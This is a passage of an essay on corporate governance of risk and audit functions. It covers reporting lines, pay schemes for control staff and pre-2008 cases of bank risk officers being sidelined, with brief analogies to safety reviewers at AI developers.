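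I would treat this as encouraging but not conclusive. By the usual rule of thumb, a strong instrument has a test statistic above 10, and this one's was 12.8 in the analysis of the crisis and 9.2 in the analysis of tail risk from 2001 to 2010. Banks of similar size also have more in common than their controls. For example, they may have entered the same new markets after a 1999 law relaxed the limits on what banks could do. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that shifts in banks' appetite for risk can't entirely explain their results.

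When they separated the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, they found that the lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns in the crisis were associated mainly with the oversight. Aebi and colleagues found something similar. In their sample, having a risk committee was associated with share returns 31 percentage points lower, but each meeting in the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. A CRO may gain little from a direct line to a committee that meets so seldom.

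### What auditors tell an audit committee

These studies assume that people with a reporting line to the board will use it. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested that assumption in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, who assessed the risk of fraud and reported either to management or to the audit committee. The auditors gave lower assessments to the committee than to management. They saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee.

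This is the opposite of what the rules on reporting lines intend, but there are plausible reasons for it. An auditor who tells a manager that fraud is likely may prompt a quiet review, and few people will hear about it if she is wrong. If she tells the committee, she may prompt a formal investigation and embarrass executives she will see the next morning. The committee may also ask why she didn't find the problem sooner.

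In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) asked 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry to judge a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. The auditors gave a more favourable recommendation when they reported to the committee than when they reported to management, which the researchers had not expected. The reporting line affected the auditors' risk assessments only where the company used internal audit as a route to management jobs. In that case, auditors who reported to senior management gave assessments closer to what management wanted.

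The experiments show that auditors may soften bad news for directors as well, and that the effect of a reporting line depends on what else the auditor has at stake. They don't show that reporting to management is better. Both experiments used invented cases, and an auditor with real evidence of fraud might behave differently. A close relationship with the audit committee may not be enough to fix the problem. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009), an Australian study of internal auditors, found that a strong relationship with the committee did not appear to affect how likely they were to report a breakdown in risk procedures.

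A committee can make it safer for the heads of risk and internal audit to deliver bad news. It could ask for every assessment in the same form, whether the risk is high or low, so that reporting a high risk doesn't amount to an accusation. It could also ask for the auditor's working draft as well as the final report. When a finding is high-risk, it could question the responsible executive before the auditor, because an auditor who is always asked first why she didn't find the problem sooner will learn to find fewer problems.

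## Pay for risk, compliance and audit staff

A committee that makes bad news easy to deliver will still hear less of it if a risk officer's warnings cut her own bonus. The obvious remedy is to stop giving risk staff a share of the profits. But a bonus with no link to profit can also put pressure on her, and generous pay may strengthen her position. Four questions about pay need separate answers:

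- how much she earns compared with the people she checks
- what the variable part of her pay depends on
- who decides how much of it she gets
- whether it comes as cash now, as cash later or in shares

A company can get one aspect of pay right and another wrong. A chief risk officer might earn as much as the head of trading but lose half her pay if she blocks his deals. An auditor's bonus might depend only on the quality of her audits, but the finance chief, whose accounts she audits, might be the one who judges that quality.

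### What a veto costs

Suppose the head of risk at a bank earns a salary of 500,000 euros and usually gets a bonus of 200,000. The bank expects a profit of 2 billion this year, of which 50 million would come from a deal that she thinks is too dangerous. The table shows what she would lose by vetoing the deal under five bonus schemes.

| What her bonus depends on | Bonus if she approves | Bonus if she vetoes | Cost of the veto |
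|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of group profit | 200,000 | 195,000 | 5,000 |
| A group profit of 2 billion, with no bonus for anything less | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 0.2% of the lending division's profit, which is 100 million with the deal | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The quality of her reviews, as judged by the risk committee | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| The same, but 40% depends on the chief executive's rating of how well she cooperates, and he halves it after the veto | 200,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

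If a risk officer's bonus is a share of group profit at a large bank, blocking a deal costs her 1% of her salary, and few people would approve a deal they thought dangerous just to avoid that loss. If her bonus depends on a profit target, blocking the deal costs her forty times as much when the deal decides whether the bank reaches the target. A bonus linked to one division also gives her a large stake, because one deal can make up half of that division's profit. A safety lead at an AI developer with one main product would be in a similar position even if her bonus depended on the whole company's results.

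The danger in the deal may not show up in this year's profit. Suppose the deal has a 10% chance of losing 600 million three years from now. The expected loss of 60 million is larger than the gain of 50 million, so the bank should refuse. Under the first scheme, approving the deal earns the head of risk 5,000 now and costs her 6,000 later on average, so she has a slight reason to refuse too. But if she has a 50% chance of leaving before then, her expected cost falls to 3,000 and she gains by approving. None of these figures include harm to people outside the company.

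Tying a risk officer's pay more closely to shareholders' interests would not necessarily make her more careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did worse in the 2007–2008 crisis.

Her bonus has no link to profit in the last two rows, but in the last one the veto costs her eight times as much as it would under a share of group profit, because the chief executive controls part of the score. A bank could truthfully report that it pays its head of risk for the quality of her work and still pay her less for objecting.

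### Measuring good control work

The risk committee also needs a way to tell good reviews from bad ones. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom predicted in 1991 that people will neglect tasks that are hard to measure if their pay depends only on other tasks. Suppose a risk officer earns a bonus of 1,000 euros per completed review. A careful review takes four days and a hasty one takes two. In 200 working days, she can earn 50,000 euros in bonuses by being careful or 100,000 by being hasty.

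Many banks try to avoid such problems with a balanced scorecard, which combines financial results with measures such as customer satisfaction and compliance with policy. *Submission to APRA's Consultation* (2019), a response to pay rules proposed by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), doubts that this works, arguing that some of the most important measures are easy to manipulate or simply wrong. For example, 86% of consumers in one Australian investigation thought they had received good financial advice, but the regulator's assessors rated only 3% of the advice they reviewed as good.

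If a bank asked its traders to rate the risk team, they might understand the team's work well and mark it down for that reason. Managers' ratings are also flawed, because managers tend to give everyone similar or overly generous scores and their own interests can influence the result.

Tying pay to a measure can also make it less reliable. A board might use a confidential staff survey to learn whether risk officers feel able to object to a product. If the head of risk's bonus depends on the results, she has a reason to encourage favorable answers.

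One way around this is for the risk committee to have outsiders pick ten reviews at random each year and examine in detail whether the evidence supported the conclusions at the time. This is slower than counting reviews, but a risk officer can't improve her score by doing more reviews badly. The sample must also include some approvals that turned out well, or she will learn that it is safest to refuse anything uncertain.

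### High pay as a sign of standing

Other staff may see a head of risk as important if she earns nearly as much as the head of trading. Such pay can also attract people who could have run a business themselves. The best-known evidence for these effects comes from American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders sold many of their loans to investors and so had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay.

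*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) uses a credit score cutoff in the market for loans with little documentation of the borrower's income. Lenders found these loans easier to sell if the borrower scored at least 620, even though a borrower with 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619. According to a later survey of the mortgage market by Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, loans just above the cutoff sold over a month faster and were significantly more likely to go bad. Lenders probably checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

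In their 2009 paper, Keys and colleagues examined what made this problem better or worse. They measured a risk manager's power by her share of the total pay of the lender's five highest-paid executives. Lenders with more powerful risk managers had lower default rates, and strong risk departments partly offset the temptation to lend carelessly.

The 620 credit score cutoff makes it easier to compare similar borrowers, but the lenders may still differ. For example, a cautious lender may both pay its risk manager well and train its sales staff to turn away doubtful customers. The risk manager's share of pay can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. If the chief executive gets a raise of 5 million, the risk manager's share falls from 10% to 8%, even though her job and pay haven't changed. The share also doesn't show whether she was paid a salary or a bonus based on loan volume.

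Relative pay is also one component of the Risk Management Index, but Ellul and Yerramilli linked most of the index's benefit to board oversight. High pay may therefore be partly a result of having a board that takes risk seriously. *Compensation of internal auditors*, a survey of 212 chief audit executives, found higher pay where the audit function was more competent and independent, which fits this explanation. If that is right, raising the pay of a risk officer whom nobody listens to would not produce the same benefit.

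### Bonuses and risk limits

Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019), in *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, ran an experiment with 269 finance professionals in Australia to isolate the effect of a bonus. According to FINSIA (2017), a professional body for the finance industry, participants had an hour to consider up to 60 investments. For each one, they did a simple calculation and decided whether to invest, and they had a risk policy to follow. Some received fixed pay, while others' pay rose with the expected profit on their investments.

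People on fixed pay were 25.1 percentage points more likely to follow the policy consistently, after controlling for age, gender, personality and other traits. PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, a summary of the work, gives the raw figures as 68.6% on fixed pay and 42.3% with the bonus. People on fixed pay also made just as many investments that complied with the policy, so the bonus did not increase useful work.

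Fixed pay only partly solved the problem, as nearly a third of the people on it still broke the policy. *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations*, published in The Conversation, suggests that some of them made mistakes and others may have enjoyed breaking rules.

They also varied the workplace culture by showing participants a short text and a picture, which they repeated during the session. A culture focused on risk raised the share of participants who complied by 16.3 percentage points compared with one focused on profit. That is a large effect for such a mild prompt, although real employees may learn to ignore a slogan that their managers don't follow. Participants with both profit-linked pay and the profit-focused culture complied least.

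The participants acted as traders choosing investments, not as the risk officers who check them. Their stakes were small, and nobody could lose a job or win a promotion. The experiment is still relevant to overseers because it shows how readily professionals will break a clear rule for money. It is less informative about cases without a clear rule, such as judging whether a safety test was thorough enough.

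### Bonuses and judgement

Moore and colleagues' experiment on pay was too small to settle whether bonuses distort judgement. In a better test, reported in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) asked experienced loan officers at commercial banks in India to assess small-business loan applications under different pay schemes.

Cole and colleagues compared three pay schemes for loan officers. The first paid them for approving loans, the second paid them only if the loans performed, and the third also penalised them for defaults. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of applicants will default, and an officer who investigates can always identify them. The reward is 20 euros a loan, and the penalty under the third scheme is 100 euros. The table shows the officer's average earnings per application.

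| Scheme | Approves everyone without checking | Checks and approves only good loans |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for each loan he approves | 20 | 14 |
| 20 for each loan that the borrower repays | 14 | 14 |
| 20 for each loan repaid, minus 100 for each default | −16 | 14 |

Checking costs him money under the first scheme, and he has no reason to bother under the second. Only the third scheme rewards him for working hard to find the bad loans.

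The experiment broadly supported this. The scheme with a penalty led officers to check applications more thoroughly and make more profitable decisions. The benefit was weaker when officers had to wait for their pay and when the bank limited how much they could lose, both of which are common in real banks. In the example, if the bank could take back only 20 euros for a default, an officer would earn 8 euros by approving everyone and 14 by checking, a difference of 6. With the full penalty, checking earned him 14 euros more than refusing everyone.

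Cole and colleagues also found that officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than under pay for performance. This suggests that pay can distort an experienced professional's assessment as well as the final decision. The finding doesn't show whether the officers believed their ratings, and some may have seen the risk but chosen a rating that justified the approval they wanted.

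Hiring naturally cautious people may not help much. The officers' response to money didn't vary with how risk-averse, optimistic or overconfident they were.

*Do loan officers' incentives lead to lax lending standards?* reports similar evidence from a real bank that tried out variable pay for small-business loan officers who had long received a fixed salary. It found that officers on the new scheme approved more loans and that the scheme led them to take risks at the bank's expense.

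These results are consistent with giving risk officers some incentives, since people checked more carefully under the right scheme. But penalties for bad loans are easiest to use when a bank makes thousands of small loans and learns within a year or two which ones fail. The head of safety at an AI developer may judge three models a year, and a dangerous ability may cause no visible harm until long after the company has paid her.

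To make up for some of this delay, banks often hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if serious problems emerge, an arrangement known as malus. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, describes a laboratory experiment in which capping bonuses could weaken effort because extra work no longer earned extra money. Malus doesn't limit the reward in that way. The participants played investment games for small sums, so the result is only suggestive.

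For a head of risk, the grounds for cancelling a bonus matter more than the delay in paying it. If the bank cancels it whenever a deal she approved loses money, she will refuse too many deals. If the bank cancels it only when she hid a problem or skipped a check, she can approve a reasonable risk without worrying about losing her bonus to bad luck.

### Internal auditors' bonuses and shares

Bonuses based on profit or revenue are common among internal auditors. FM magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) reports on a survey of 1,600 internal auditors in North America. About 50% of chief audit executives received such bonuses, as did 48% of audit managers and 39% of audit staff. Those who received them reported higher job satisfaction and loyalty, and according to the survey's report, their objectivity had not suffered.

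Auditors' own answers can't establish that, since people can badly underestimate their own bias, as Moore and colleagues' agents did. Greater loyalty to the company also has drawbacks as well as benefits, because an auditor sometimes has to report things its executives would rather keep quiet.

The experiments are more worrying, but their results are inconsistent. Schneider (2003) found that internal auditors whose pay depended on the share price could be more lenient about breaches of accounting rules. He didn't find this for auditors who owned shares outright or whose pay depended on earnings. That is puzzling, since auditors who own shares also gain when the price rises. A later experiment with 116 accounting students did find that bonuses for meeting earnings targets could impair objectivity.

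External auditors can rely on internal auditors' work only if they consider the internal auditors competent and objective. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?*, expected external auditors to be less willing to do so when chief internal auditors' bonuses were linked to company performance. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they surveyed 183 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and examined their financial data for 2006. External auditors have to do more testing themselves if they trust the internal auditors less, and the researchers found a link between these bonuses and the fees that companies paid their external auditors.

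This doesn't prove that the bonuses biased anyone, but it shows that they can harm a company even if they didn't. An AI developer that wants outsiders to trust its internal safety reviews would face the same problem if the reviewers' pay rose with sales of the models they reviewed.

### Pay rules at banks

Regulators drew the same conclusion after the crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published principles in 2009 under which banks should pay control staff independently of the business areas they oversee and in keeping with their importance. European Union law requires banks to reward these staff for meeting the objectives of their own functions, regardless of the results of the businesses they control. It also requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers.

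US bank regulators issued similar, nonbinding guidance in 2010, under which banks should base incentive pay for risk and control staff mainly on how well they do their own jobs, with little weight on the financial results of the units they review. The same year, Congress told the regulators to restrict pay that encourages inappropriate risks, and they proposed rules in 2011 and 2016.

The rules work best for staff in the middle of a bank. A risk officer who watches property lending can have a bonus that doesn't depend on property lending. But a chief risk officer oversees the whole bank, so any bonus tied to the bank's profit depends on the businesses she oversees. The bonus pool, the total that a bank sets aside for bonuses each year, creates the same problem. If the pool halves after a bad year, her bonus may halve too, even if the committee gives her the top rating. To avoid this, the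 bank would have to set her bonus aside before it knew the year's profit, or pay her only a salary.

The European rule deals more directly than the others with who sets the pay, but it helps little if the committee relies on the chief executive's appraisal.

### Would flat pay drive good people away?

A bank that pays its risk officers only a salary may lose them to competitors or to its own trading floor. People who understand complex products well enough to question them can usually earn a bonus by selling them. If the best ones leave, the bank may be left with risk staff who are honest but don't understand what the traders are doing.

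Banks can answer much of this objection by changing the form of pay without reducing the amount. The head of risk in the earlier example could receive a salary of 700,000 euros instead of a salary of 500,000 and a bonus averaging 200,000. The bank would spend the same on average, and many people would prefer the certainty. Some who particularly liked having a stake in the profits might still leave. The experiment by Sheedy and colleagues offers some reassurance about effort, but it can't show who would leave, because participants couldn't go to another employer.

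Bonuses also let a bank cut its costs in a bad year without dismissing anybody, but the saving from control staff is small. If a bank has 500 of them earning 100,000 euros on average, and a fifth of that is variable, cutting all their bonuses would save 10 million euros, or 0.5% of the 2 billion profit in the example. The argument is stronger for traders and salespeople, who number in the thousands.

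Promotion is another way to reward good work. *Submission to APRA's Consultation* points out that companies don't usually promote people every year, so they can judge performance over a longer period than an annual bonus allows. This suits risk work, where mistakes take time to appear, but only if the promotion is within the risk function or the board decides it. Otherwise, a risk officer who hopes to run the lending department has an incentive to please its managers.

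High fixed pay can give whoever is able to dismiss the head of risk more power over her than a bonus scheme would. If she earns a fixed salary of 700,000, no single veto reduces her pay. But if the best job she could find elsewhere pays 400,000, dismissal would cost her 300,000 a year, which is more than she would lose under any of the five bonus schemes.

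## Risk officers sidelined or dismissed at banks before the 2008 crisis

Executives can sideline a risk officer without dismissing her by leaving her title and salary unchanged but ignoring her. Outsiders can easily miss this, because the annual report still names a head of risk and the organisation chart still shows her reporting to the board.

Executives usually sideline a risk officer in several steps, which can come in any order. They may stop inviting her to the meetings where they make decisions, so that she hears about a product only after they have promised it to customers. They may cut her budget, or raise a lending limit each time the business reaches it. They may stop her reporting directly to the board, for example by having the finance chief summarise her warnings. They may also replace her with someone from the business, and the risk function may then stay weak for years if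 her successor doesn't know enough to challenge anybody.

Any of these steps can have an innocent explanation. A limit may have been too low, or the bank may be cutting every department's budget. They are more suspicious when several follow a warning.

New Century, once the second-largest American subprime lender (a lender to people with poor credit records), weakened two of its internal control groups. *All In*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crisis, describes both cases. When quality assurance staff found severe errors in the loans they checked, Brad Morrice, then chief operating officer, recommended leaving their results out of the statistics the company used to track its loans. The company later dissolved the quality assurance department. That same year, internal auditors rated the loan production department unsatisfactory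 in seven of nine reviews. Patrick Flanagan, who ran the mortgage subsidiary, cut the auditors' budget and complained that the group "tries to dictate business practices instead of audit". Auditors can overstep their role in that way, but cutting their budget would not have corrected it.

### Paul Moore's warnings at HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001, when the mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland. In October 2008 it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funding, and Lloyds TSB took it over. The fullest account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). These regulators replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had supervised HBOS.

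Paul Moore, a former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS throughout 2004. He oversaw compliance with the FSA's rules and reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2009, Moore said he had told the board to slow down because the bank's sales culture was out of balance with its controls. *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, reports that he also said the finance director had prevented the board from minuting this properly. Strategic Risk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* quotes him comparing the job to being "in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker".

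The FSA was also worried about the bank's controls. In January 2004, one of its directors told the chief executive, James Crosby, that HBOS was an outlier and that its controls were inadequate and behind the rest of the industry. But later that year the accounting firm PwC reviewed the bank's risk management at the FSA's request and concluded that it was generally working well, though it said Moore's area had been reorganised too recently to judge.

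In autumn 2004, HBOS was planning a more senior post of group risk director, who would report to Crosby instead of the finance director. On 25 October, Ellis told the FSA in confidence that Jo Dawson would get the job and that Moore would be one of her two direct reports. Moore told the FSA that he learned of his redundancy on 8 November. HBOS created the post in January 2005, so on paper the risk function gained a better reporting line just after one of its most senior members had left.

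In December Moore took his solicitor to a meeting with the FSA. He alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well, that Crosby had broken the bank's own personnel policies, and that Dawson was unfit for her post. He also said that the retail division resisted challenge but that he had good relations with the others. He sued HBOS for unfair dismissal and settled out of court. The public heard his story only in February 2009, when the parliamentary committee released his evidence. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from that post.

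### What KPMG and the regulator concluded

HBOS had KPMG investigate Moore's allegations, and the FSA delayed approving Dawson in the meantime. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. It concluded in April 2005 that Moore had strengthened his team, but that his relationships with the retail business and other important colleagues had deteriorated, and that this was a key factor in his removal. It found no evidence that HBOS had made him redundant for doing his job too well, and it considered Dawson's appointment appropriate.

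KPMG was a poor choice of investigator. It was HBOS's external auditor, Moore was a former KPMG partner, and one of the two partners on the investigation had worked in the same team as him. The FSA wanted Moore to consent formally to the choice, but it didn't press HBOS to ask him. The FSA was still rejecting Moore's claims and defending KPMG as sufficiently independent in 2009, when The Independent published *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*. The FCA and PRA later called the appointment inappropriate even by the standards of the time.

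Some evidence favours KPMG, though. Moore told the later inquiry that he hadn't objected to KPMG or its partners at the outset. Crosby complained that the investigators had interviewed too many people, for too long and in too hostile a style, which doesn't suggest they were trying to please him. The FCA and PRA thought the investigation was comprehensive and didn't overturn its conclusions.

KPMG relied heavily on the non-executive directors (outside board members), who criticised Moore so strongly that KPMG thought the case against him largely incontestable. But directors might say much the same about a risk officer whether he was hard to work with or kept bringing them unwelcome news. The non-executives' judgement of risk was also limited. The FCA and PRA found that, excluding the chairman, eleven non-executives served between 2005 and 2008, and only one of them had ever worked in the operations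 of a bank. He joined in 2007.

Moore has also argued, in comments reported by the Scottish financial journalist Fraser, that his post couldn't have been redundant because the FSA required banks to have someone in it. But the FSA required someone to oversee compliance, and HBOS put Dawson forward for that role, so the bank could meet the requirement without keeping Moore.

The evidence doesn't settle why Moore lost his job. His relationships had clearly broken down, but nobody has shown how much of that was due to the way he behaved and how much to what he was saying.

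### Risk management at HBOS after Moore

Dawson's background was in sales. An FSA manager told Crosby that he was worried about her openness with the regulator and about her having to oversee advisory sales, which she used to run. Crosby replied that she had every reason to succeed because she wanted to use the job as a "launch pad for a more senior role". HBOS had hired a recruitment firm to look for outside candidates, but after the FSA accepted PwC's findings, it decided to appoint internally, partly because outsiders cost much more.

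Dawson's other direct report, Angela Smith, had also applied for the job. In March 2005, she told the FSA that senior management placed little weight on improving risk management in the business, and that the board had consciously decided not to provide enough resources. An FSA official noted that losing out to Dawson might explain why Smith was so negative. Smith left later that year. By the end of 2005, HBOS had lost Ellis, Moore and Smith, its three most senior and qualified people responsible for risk.

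HBOS then promoted Dawson after about a year and replaced her with Dan Watkins, who moved on after 18 months. Peter Hickman succeeded him. The FCA and PRA concluded that none of the three was a risk specialist, and that the first two moved on just as they had gained some experience. This kind of turnover looks like success to everyone involved, and a bank has no need to dismiss a risk director who knows that a better job is coming.

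Dawson disputed some of this. She said she had a strong team, including a former partner from a large consultancy who gave her full-time technical support. The chairman of the audit committee told the FSA in 2006 that Watkins was the best head of risk he had seen at HBOS and that the risk function had become much more influential.

But the risk directors had little formal power. Dawson told a parliamentary commission that her function could influence decisions but not veto them. Her team had limited involvement in business planning, she said, and the chief executive and finance director didn't invite it to the meetings where they questioned each division's plans. When lending in the corporate division reached a limit, the risk committee usually raised the limit. The group's risk staff found weaknesses in the Australian business but couldn't get its managers to fix them.

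The risk staff also checked loans too late, sampling them after approval and only to see whether the business had followed its process. Internal auditors didn't assess the quality of lending decisions because they thought the risk staff or the business had the necessary expertise.

Dawson recalled that almost every report on the corporate division, from both the risk staff and internal audit, described steady improvement until early 2008. A board that received those reports could believe it was listening to its risk function. But in the summer of 2008, an FSA team concluded that the risk function had been weak and hadn't pressed the corporate division to look at its loans as a whole.

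Moore's warnings only partly match HBOS's losses, so they don't show that the bank would have survived if it had kept him. His 2004 complaint to the FSA was about sales and resistance to challenge in the retail division. The FCA and PRA attribute the failure mainly to other things, including commercial property loans and a heavy reliance on borrowing from financial markets. His warnings and the regulators' explanation overlap on the pace of growth, which Moore said was too fast.

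### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, an American savings bank that lent heavily on mortgages, had two chief risk officers in the years before it failed. Both testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2010.

James Vanasek was chief credit officer and then chief risk officer at Washington Mutual from 1999 to 2005. *Statement of James G. Vanasek* (Vanasek, 2010) describes how he tried to cap the share of high-risk loans and limit mortgages made without verifying the borrower's income. He also halted loans to people who didn't plan to live in the property. But he doubted that these limits were very effective, because he lacked solid support from the executives. Managers encouraged exceptions to lending policy, and loan staff threatened to leave for a competitor when the bank rejected loans they had submitted.

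At a management retreat in 2004, Vanasek spoke after a senior executive who had been promoting the bank's slogan, "The Power of Yes", and told the audience of thousands that it needed to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No". He also asked the chief executive to publish a full-page newspaper advertisement disowning some of the industry's lending practices, though he expected the bank to lose some business as a result. The chief executive never answered. Vanasek could speak freely, and he kept his post and his access to the chief executive until he retired, but he did not change very much.

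Outsiders don't always support a bank's risk officers. Vanasek says the bank's external auditor forced him to cut its $1.8 billion reserve for bad loans by $500 million or risk losing the certification of its accounts. Accountants wanted reserves to reflect recent losses, which were low, while Vanasek wanted to save for a downturn.

His successor, Ronald Cathcart, had more success at first. According to *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (Cathcart, 2010), he tightened the criteria for subprime loans, limited the bank's exposure to California and set up regular reports to the board. The bank made significantly fewer new subprime loans in 2006 than in 2005, which he attributes partly to these controls.

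That changed as the market fell in late 2007 and early 2008. Executives increasingly left Cathcart out of meetings about the crisis, including those with the bank's financial advisers. He stopped receiving board papers in advance, and senior management, which set the agenda for board meetings, dropped him from it. He feared that neither the directors nor the regulators were seeing up-to-date estimates of losses, so he took his concerns to both. In February 2008, he told one director that he could no longer do his job. Within several weeks, the chairman dismissed him. Courthouse News identifies the chairman as Kerry Killinger, who was also the chief executive.

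Cathcart's experience shows that a formal line to the board is of little use if executives control the board's agenda, and that an appeal to a director can fail when the risk officer's complaint is partly about the chairman.

Regulators seized the bank in September 2008. Cathcart's dismissal can't have caused most of the losses, because the bank had made the loans years earlier. But the directors lost a source of bad news that might have helped them raise money or sell the bank sooner.

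Washington Mutual's executives gave the Senate a different account. The Los Angeles Times article *WaMu executives testify before Senate, defend their job performance* quotes Stephen Rotella, the bank's president, as saying that they and their staff worked hard to reduce the risks until the day regulators seized the bank. Subprime lending did fall in 2006, which gives him some support, although Cathcart claims part of the credit for the fall.

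### Lehman Brothers, Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae and AIG

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, expanded its corporate lending and property business even as the subprime market weakened. According to the blog of Financial Training Partners, a training company, Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, resisted taking more risk in 2007, and the bank replaced her that autumn with its finance chief, who had no experience of risk management. The blog gets the first name of her successor, Christopher O'Meara, wrong, so its account of the reasons for the change deserves caution. The change itself fits the last step of sidelining, since a finance chief who takes over risk has just spent years trying to meet earnings targets.

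Lehman also loosened its risk controls to make room for more lending. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner testified to the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out many of its riskiest assets, such as commercial property, and were meaningless at best. When Lehman collapsed in September 2008, none of the bankers who met at the New York Federal Reserve to discuss a rescue believed its valuation of its property assets, according to the FCIC's *The Bankruptcy of Lehman*.

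In 2004, David Andrukonis, the chief risk officer of Freddie Mac, which bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed them, urged the company to stop buying loans for which nobody had checked the borrower's income or assets. Richard Syron, the chief executive, dismissed him in 2005. Syron later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Andrukonis's worries about looser standards were one of the reasons, which is unusually strong evidence because it comes from the person who dismissed him. He described their dispute as a legitimate difference of opinion and admitted that Andrukonis had foreseen the market better than most people.

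At Fannie Mae, Enrico Dallavecchia complained to the chief executive, Daniel Mudd, in July 2007 that he faced a 16% budget cut while the company was preparing to take more credit risk without proper controls. The business executives may not have been ignoring the danger, since FCIC's *The Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* reports that they saw an opportunity after August 2007, because competitors had left the market and the company could charge more for taking a risk. Dallavecchia kept his post until August 2008, the month before the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

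AIG Financial Products, a unit of the American insurer AIG, sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. Joseph St. Denis, an accountant rather than a risk officer, joined the unit in 2006 to oversee accounting policy. He told a congressional committee in 2008 that the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, had deliberately kept him out of valuing these contracts because he feared St. Denis would interfere. St. Denis resigned in the autumn of 2007. AIG's auditors later found a serious weakness in how it valued the contracts, and the government rescued the company in September 2008.

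### Comparing the cases

The table shows which steps occurred in each case. A dash means there is no clear evidence of that step, though it may have happened.

| Company and officer | Left out of meetings or decisions | Budget cut | Limits or warnings overruled | Reports diverted | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS, Moore | – | – | Board didn't slow down, by his account | Warning not properly minuted, by his account | Redundancy |
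| HBOS, the risk directors | Not invited to planning meetings | – | Limits raised when reached | – | First two moved to other posts within 18 months |
| Washington Mutual, Vanasek | – | – | Managers encouraged exceptions | – | Retirement |
| Washington Mutual, Cathcart | Left out of crisis meetings | – | – | Dropped from the board's agenda | Dismissal |
| Lehman Brothers, Antoncic | – | – | Controls loosened | – | Replacement by the finance chief |
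| Freddie Mac, Andrukonis | – | – | Loan purchases continued | – | Dismissal |
| Fannie Mae, Dallavecchia | – | 16% cut, by his account | – | – | Departure in August 2008 |
| AIG Financial Products, St. Denis | Kept out of valuations | – | – | – | Resignation |
| New Century, quality assurance and audit staff | – | Audit budget cut | – | Executive wanted findings left out of loan statistics | Quality assurance department dissolved |

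None of the officers went through every step. Executives overruled or ignored most of them, which required no action against the officers personally. Budget cuts appear only twice, perhaps because investigators looked for dramatic confrontations rather than staffing figures. Only Cathcart and Andrukonis lost their posts clearly against their will soon after a well-documented dispute. A rule against unfair dismissal would not have helped Vanasek, whom nobody tried to dismiss.

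### Why these cases can mislead

We know about these risk officers because their companies all failed or needed a rescue. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, says that his subcommittee used Washington Mutual as a case history to illustrate how banks took on too much risk. A case history is a reasonable way to explain a crisis, but it can't show whether sidelining risk officers makes a bank more likely to fail. For that, we also need to know how often risk officers were sidelined at banks that survived.

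Suppose 20 of 100 banks fail, and 12 of those 20 had sidelined their head of risk. The table shows two possibilities for the other 80.

| Surviving banks that sidelined their head of risk | Failure rate of banks that did so | Failure rate of other banks |
|---|---|---|
| 48 out of 80 | 20% (12 of 60) | 20% (8 of 40) |
| 8 out of 80 | 60% (12 of 20) | 10% (8 of 80) |

The figures for the 12 failed banks are the same in both rows. Sidelining is common everywhere and has no connection with failure in the first row, but it is a strong warning sign in the second.

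Investigators make the problem worse because they can demand emails and question executives at a failed bank, while disputes at surviving banks stay private. In the first row, if they found every case at the failed banks but only one in ten at the survivors, the public would hear of 12 cases at failed banks and about five at survivors. Sidelining would then seem closely linked to failure even though the two were unrelated.

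Some of these officers would have left anyway. If one bank in five replaces its head of risk each year for ordinary reasons, about 59% of banks will do so at least once in four years (1 − 0.8⁴). A replacement shortly before a crisis is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if the successor knows less about risk than the person who left, as at HBOS and Lehman.

Warnings create a similar problem, because cautious risk officers give many and most don't come true that year. If a risk officer had predicted a property crash in 1999 and the bank had replaced her in 2001 because it thought her too pessimistic, she would not have been invited to testify to a Senate committee. Her chief executive might even have been right to replace her, if the bank went on to lend safely for several years.

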